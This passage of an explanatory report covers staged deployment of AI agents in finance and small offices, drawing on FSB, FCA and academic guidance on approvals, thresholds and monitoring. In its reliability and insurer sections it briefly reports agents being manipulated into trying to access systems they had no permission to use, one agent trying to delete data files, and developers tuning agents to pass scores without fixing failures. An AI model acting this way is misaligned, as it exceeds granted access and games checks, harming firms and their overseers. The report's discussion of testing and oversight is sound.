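Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a closed pilot to real work. They compare this to the certification an aircraft system needs before it enters service. Organisations would also report incidents, study their causes, and use the findings in later decisions about the agent.

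The thresholds should rise with the agent's autonomy, because every error takes effect when nobody reviews the output first. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person can catch their errors in review. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but could be unacceptable working alone. The thresholds can also differ by job. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and predictability in customer service, and stricter safety requirements for destructive operations by an agent that writes code.

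Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a good score is not enough. Developers can tune an agent to score well without fixing what makes it fail, and an agent can be perfectly consistent in pursuing something its user never wanted. They recommend keeping human oversight, closed testing and monitoring alongside the scores, and repeating the tests over time because the conditions around an agent change.

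This advice is reasoned by analogy with older industries. The Princeton tests show that models differ in reliability, but they did not measure whether thresholds reduced losses at any organisation.

### What regulators ask of financial firms

Regulators have written more about staged use in finance than in any other field. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* as a draft on 10 June 2026 and in final form on 15 October. The document sets out 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

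The draft describes a sequence much like the one for the cleaning contract, in which a firm can require approval at each stage, from supervised experiments in a controlled environment to a pilot and then deployment. Firms often start with noncritical work and extend the AI to critical operations as they gain confidence. The FSB wants them to reassess the risk when they do this. It also prefers that firms set thresholds for acceptable performance before they see the results, though it acknowledges that this may be harder with agents.

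An unimportant task can still be risky. The FSB gives the example of an agent whose job matters little to the firm but whose login gives it access to a large amount of sensitive data. The practice's agent would pose this risk if the login it used to file receipts could also open the payroll.

For agents that handle money, the draft lists specific controls:

- A person, or two people, must approve any transaction above a set value.
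- Agents have no direct access to payment systems, so a person carries out the payment.
- The firm keeps a record of every transaction an agent makes.
- Measured performance triggers a change from one form of human oversight to another.

Under the draft, firms should also check for "rubber-stamping", where staff approve whatever an agent recommends. In one example, a firm bars a new agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have run further tests, in which they try to persuade the agent to exceed its limits. Some banks go further by certifying each agent for a defined range of uses and recording that range in a central inventory.

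The FSB's final version is stricter about agents than its draft. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person. The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret a goal in unexpected ways. An employer can expect a new bookkeeper who has handled small bills sensibly for a year to handle large ones sensibly too, but the same record is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle large bills.

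*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) is a review for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. It describes a spectrum of autonomy with the same five roles for the person, from operator to observer, that Feng and colleagues proposed. Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous and judges the existing regulatory framework sound. The review's seven recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models and expanding the FCA's AI Lab, which the FSB cites as an example of a controlled environment for testing.

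The FCA followed on 19 October with examples of good and poor practice. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. The regulator's observations include no counts, so they show that some firms skip stages, but not how many do or what the consequences were.

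Most of these documents only advise.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| The FCA's Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Binding on the firms they cover |
| The FCA's October examples | No new rules; they illustrate how to apply the existing ones to AI |
| Mills's review | Recommendations that the FCA's board and executives may accept or reject |
| The FSB's 12 practices | Voluntary |
| Rabanser and colleagues' thresholds | Academic advice |

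The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives answerable for their areas. Neither exempts decisions made by an AI agent. Advice can also become closer to a requirement over time. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the FSB's practices to influence how supervisors treat firms. None of this binds an architecture practice in New York, but the practice can still borrow the ideas.

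### What banks and insurers have tried

Mills found that UK retail financial firms mostly keep a person in the loop, though some are already piloting or introducing more autonomous uses. The FSB's draft gives results from several deployments around the world without naming the firms.

At one large international bank, an agent has become central to the fraud defences without any authority to act alone. It watches for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules to detect them, and the fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier, but the agent may not account for the whole fall, because the bank may have changed other defences in that time or criminals may have moved elsewhere.

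Other firms report that drafts save a lot of time. An insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary assessment used to spend one to three days on each. Its system now produces a draft in about 45 seconds, though that probably leaves out the underwriters' review. A medium-sized bank cut the time for a first credit proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Its system extracted financial data with just over 80% accuracy, so someone still has to check the figures.

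The firms supplied these success stories themselves, so failed projects are less likely to appear among them. The draft does include one trial after which a bank postponed a machine-learning model for its trading business and kept its existing method. The bank found that the model didn't consistently beat that method, and that the model's training data didn't match the conditions it would meet.

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a life insurer that tested AI agents before deploying them. In the tests, people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. If this had first happened in live use, the insurer might have lost the files.

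### Conditions that a trial misses

The most obvious objection to staging is that an agent can pass every trial and still fail in a situation that none of them contained. A trial with three suppliers doesn't test how the agent handles a month-end with 60 invoices, two of them duplicates. The 95% confidence in the earlier table applies only to tasks like those in the trial.

The owner can reduce the danger by widening the agent's authority one change at a time. If she raises the payment limit, adds ten suppliers and connects a second bank account in the same week, she won't know which change caused a failure. If she raises only the limit, from $50 to $150, she can test the agent on larger orders while risking no more than $150 on each. Each extension is then another trial, with a possible loss she has already decided she can afford.

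A trial at a single office can't reveal failures that appear only when many firms use the same agent. Mills warns that shared reliance on similar models could make firms behave alike and fail together. A thousand offices might each finish a trial without errors, then all pay the same forged invoice on the same day because their agents share a weakness. Regulators and the companies that run the agents are better placed to spot such a weakness, and Mills recommends that the FCA have its own AI tools to detect risks across the whole system.

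### When the provider changes the model

A trial measures one model in one harness with one set of instructions, so its results may no longer apply if the provider replaces the model. An agent's behaviour can also change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to the final FSB report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

A small firm may have serious difficulty finishing a trial before the model changes. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. If the practice needs seven and a half months to collect 300 payments and its provider changes the model every three months, it will never finish a trial on a single model. A larger company with thousands of invoices a week could finish in days.

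The practice can avoid repeating much of the work by keeping its simulation scenarios and rerunning them after every change. A new model that passes them can move through the later stages faster than the first, because some of the earlier evidence still holds. The payment limits still work, the owner's record of catching planted errors still applies, and the scenarios cover mistakes the office has already seen. However, she has to measure the agent's own error rate again.

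She also needs to know when the model changes. The FSB's draft describes banks whose contracts require AI suppliers to give notice of changes. It adds that returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. A twelve-person practice has little power to negotiate such terms, but it can choose a provider that announces updates and lets customers delay them.

A small firm can't use live trials to prove that serious failures are rarer than one in 1,000, because the model will change before the firm has run enough trials. The firm has to protect itself against these failures by limiting what the agent can access.

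### Approvals that prove nothing

The owner might also widen the agent's authority because of actions she approved without reading. Suppose the agent makes errors in 2% of its actions and she is asked to approve 100 actions. If she catches 70% of errors, there is still a 24% chance that she refuses nothing. If she catches only 5%, the chance is 90%. So 100 approvals with no refusals could come from an excellent agent or an inattentive owner.

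For this reason, the approval stage in the first table counts actions that a later check finds correct, whether or not she approved them. The planted errors show when she has begun to skim. If she catches fewer than 14 of 20, the agent's authority should stay the same while she cuts the number of prompts or has the software show the invoice beside each payment. Large firms can look for the same pattern in their records, as the FSB suggests.

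### The cost of waiting

A cautious trial also has a drawback, because the practice's owner keeps doing work that the agent might already do well. For financial firms, the FSB lists weaker competitiveness and a reduced ability to detect cyber threats among the risks of not adopting AI.

However, much of the benefit comes before an agent is allowed to act alone. The fraud agent, the insurer's assessments and the credit proposals all saved time or money while people still approved the results. If the practice waits, it gives up only the extra savings from an agent that acts alone instead of drafting or asking first. For the cleaning contract, that may be a few minutes a month.

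The objection is right about small actions. By the review formula, reviewing an action that could lose only $20 costs more than it saves. An agent that has passed its simulation could start filing messages alone on the first day if its login can't delete them. Keeping it in the drafting stage for months would add negligible safety. The FSB's practices likewise allow lighter controls for uses with low importance and low risk.

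### Staged against immediate deployment

To test staged widening directly, researchers could take a few hundred similar offices, give half of them an agent with full authority at once, and widen the agent's authority in stages in the other half. After a year, they would compare the money lost, the hours saved and the number of outsiders who received something they shouldn't have. Rabanser and colleagues tested models rather than ways of introducing them, and the FSB's case studies describe single firms with no comparison group.

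The case for staging therefore rests on arithmetic and on incidents like the one at the life insurer, where a test exposed a dangerous failure with little harm. Those reasons are strong for actions that could lose thousands of dollars, because a few months of approvals are a small burden compared with one bad payment. They are much weaker for tasks where a mistake means a misfiled email, and an experiment might well find that offices do better by skipping the early stages for such work.
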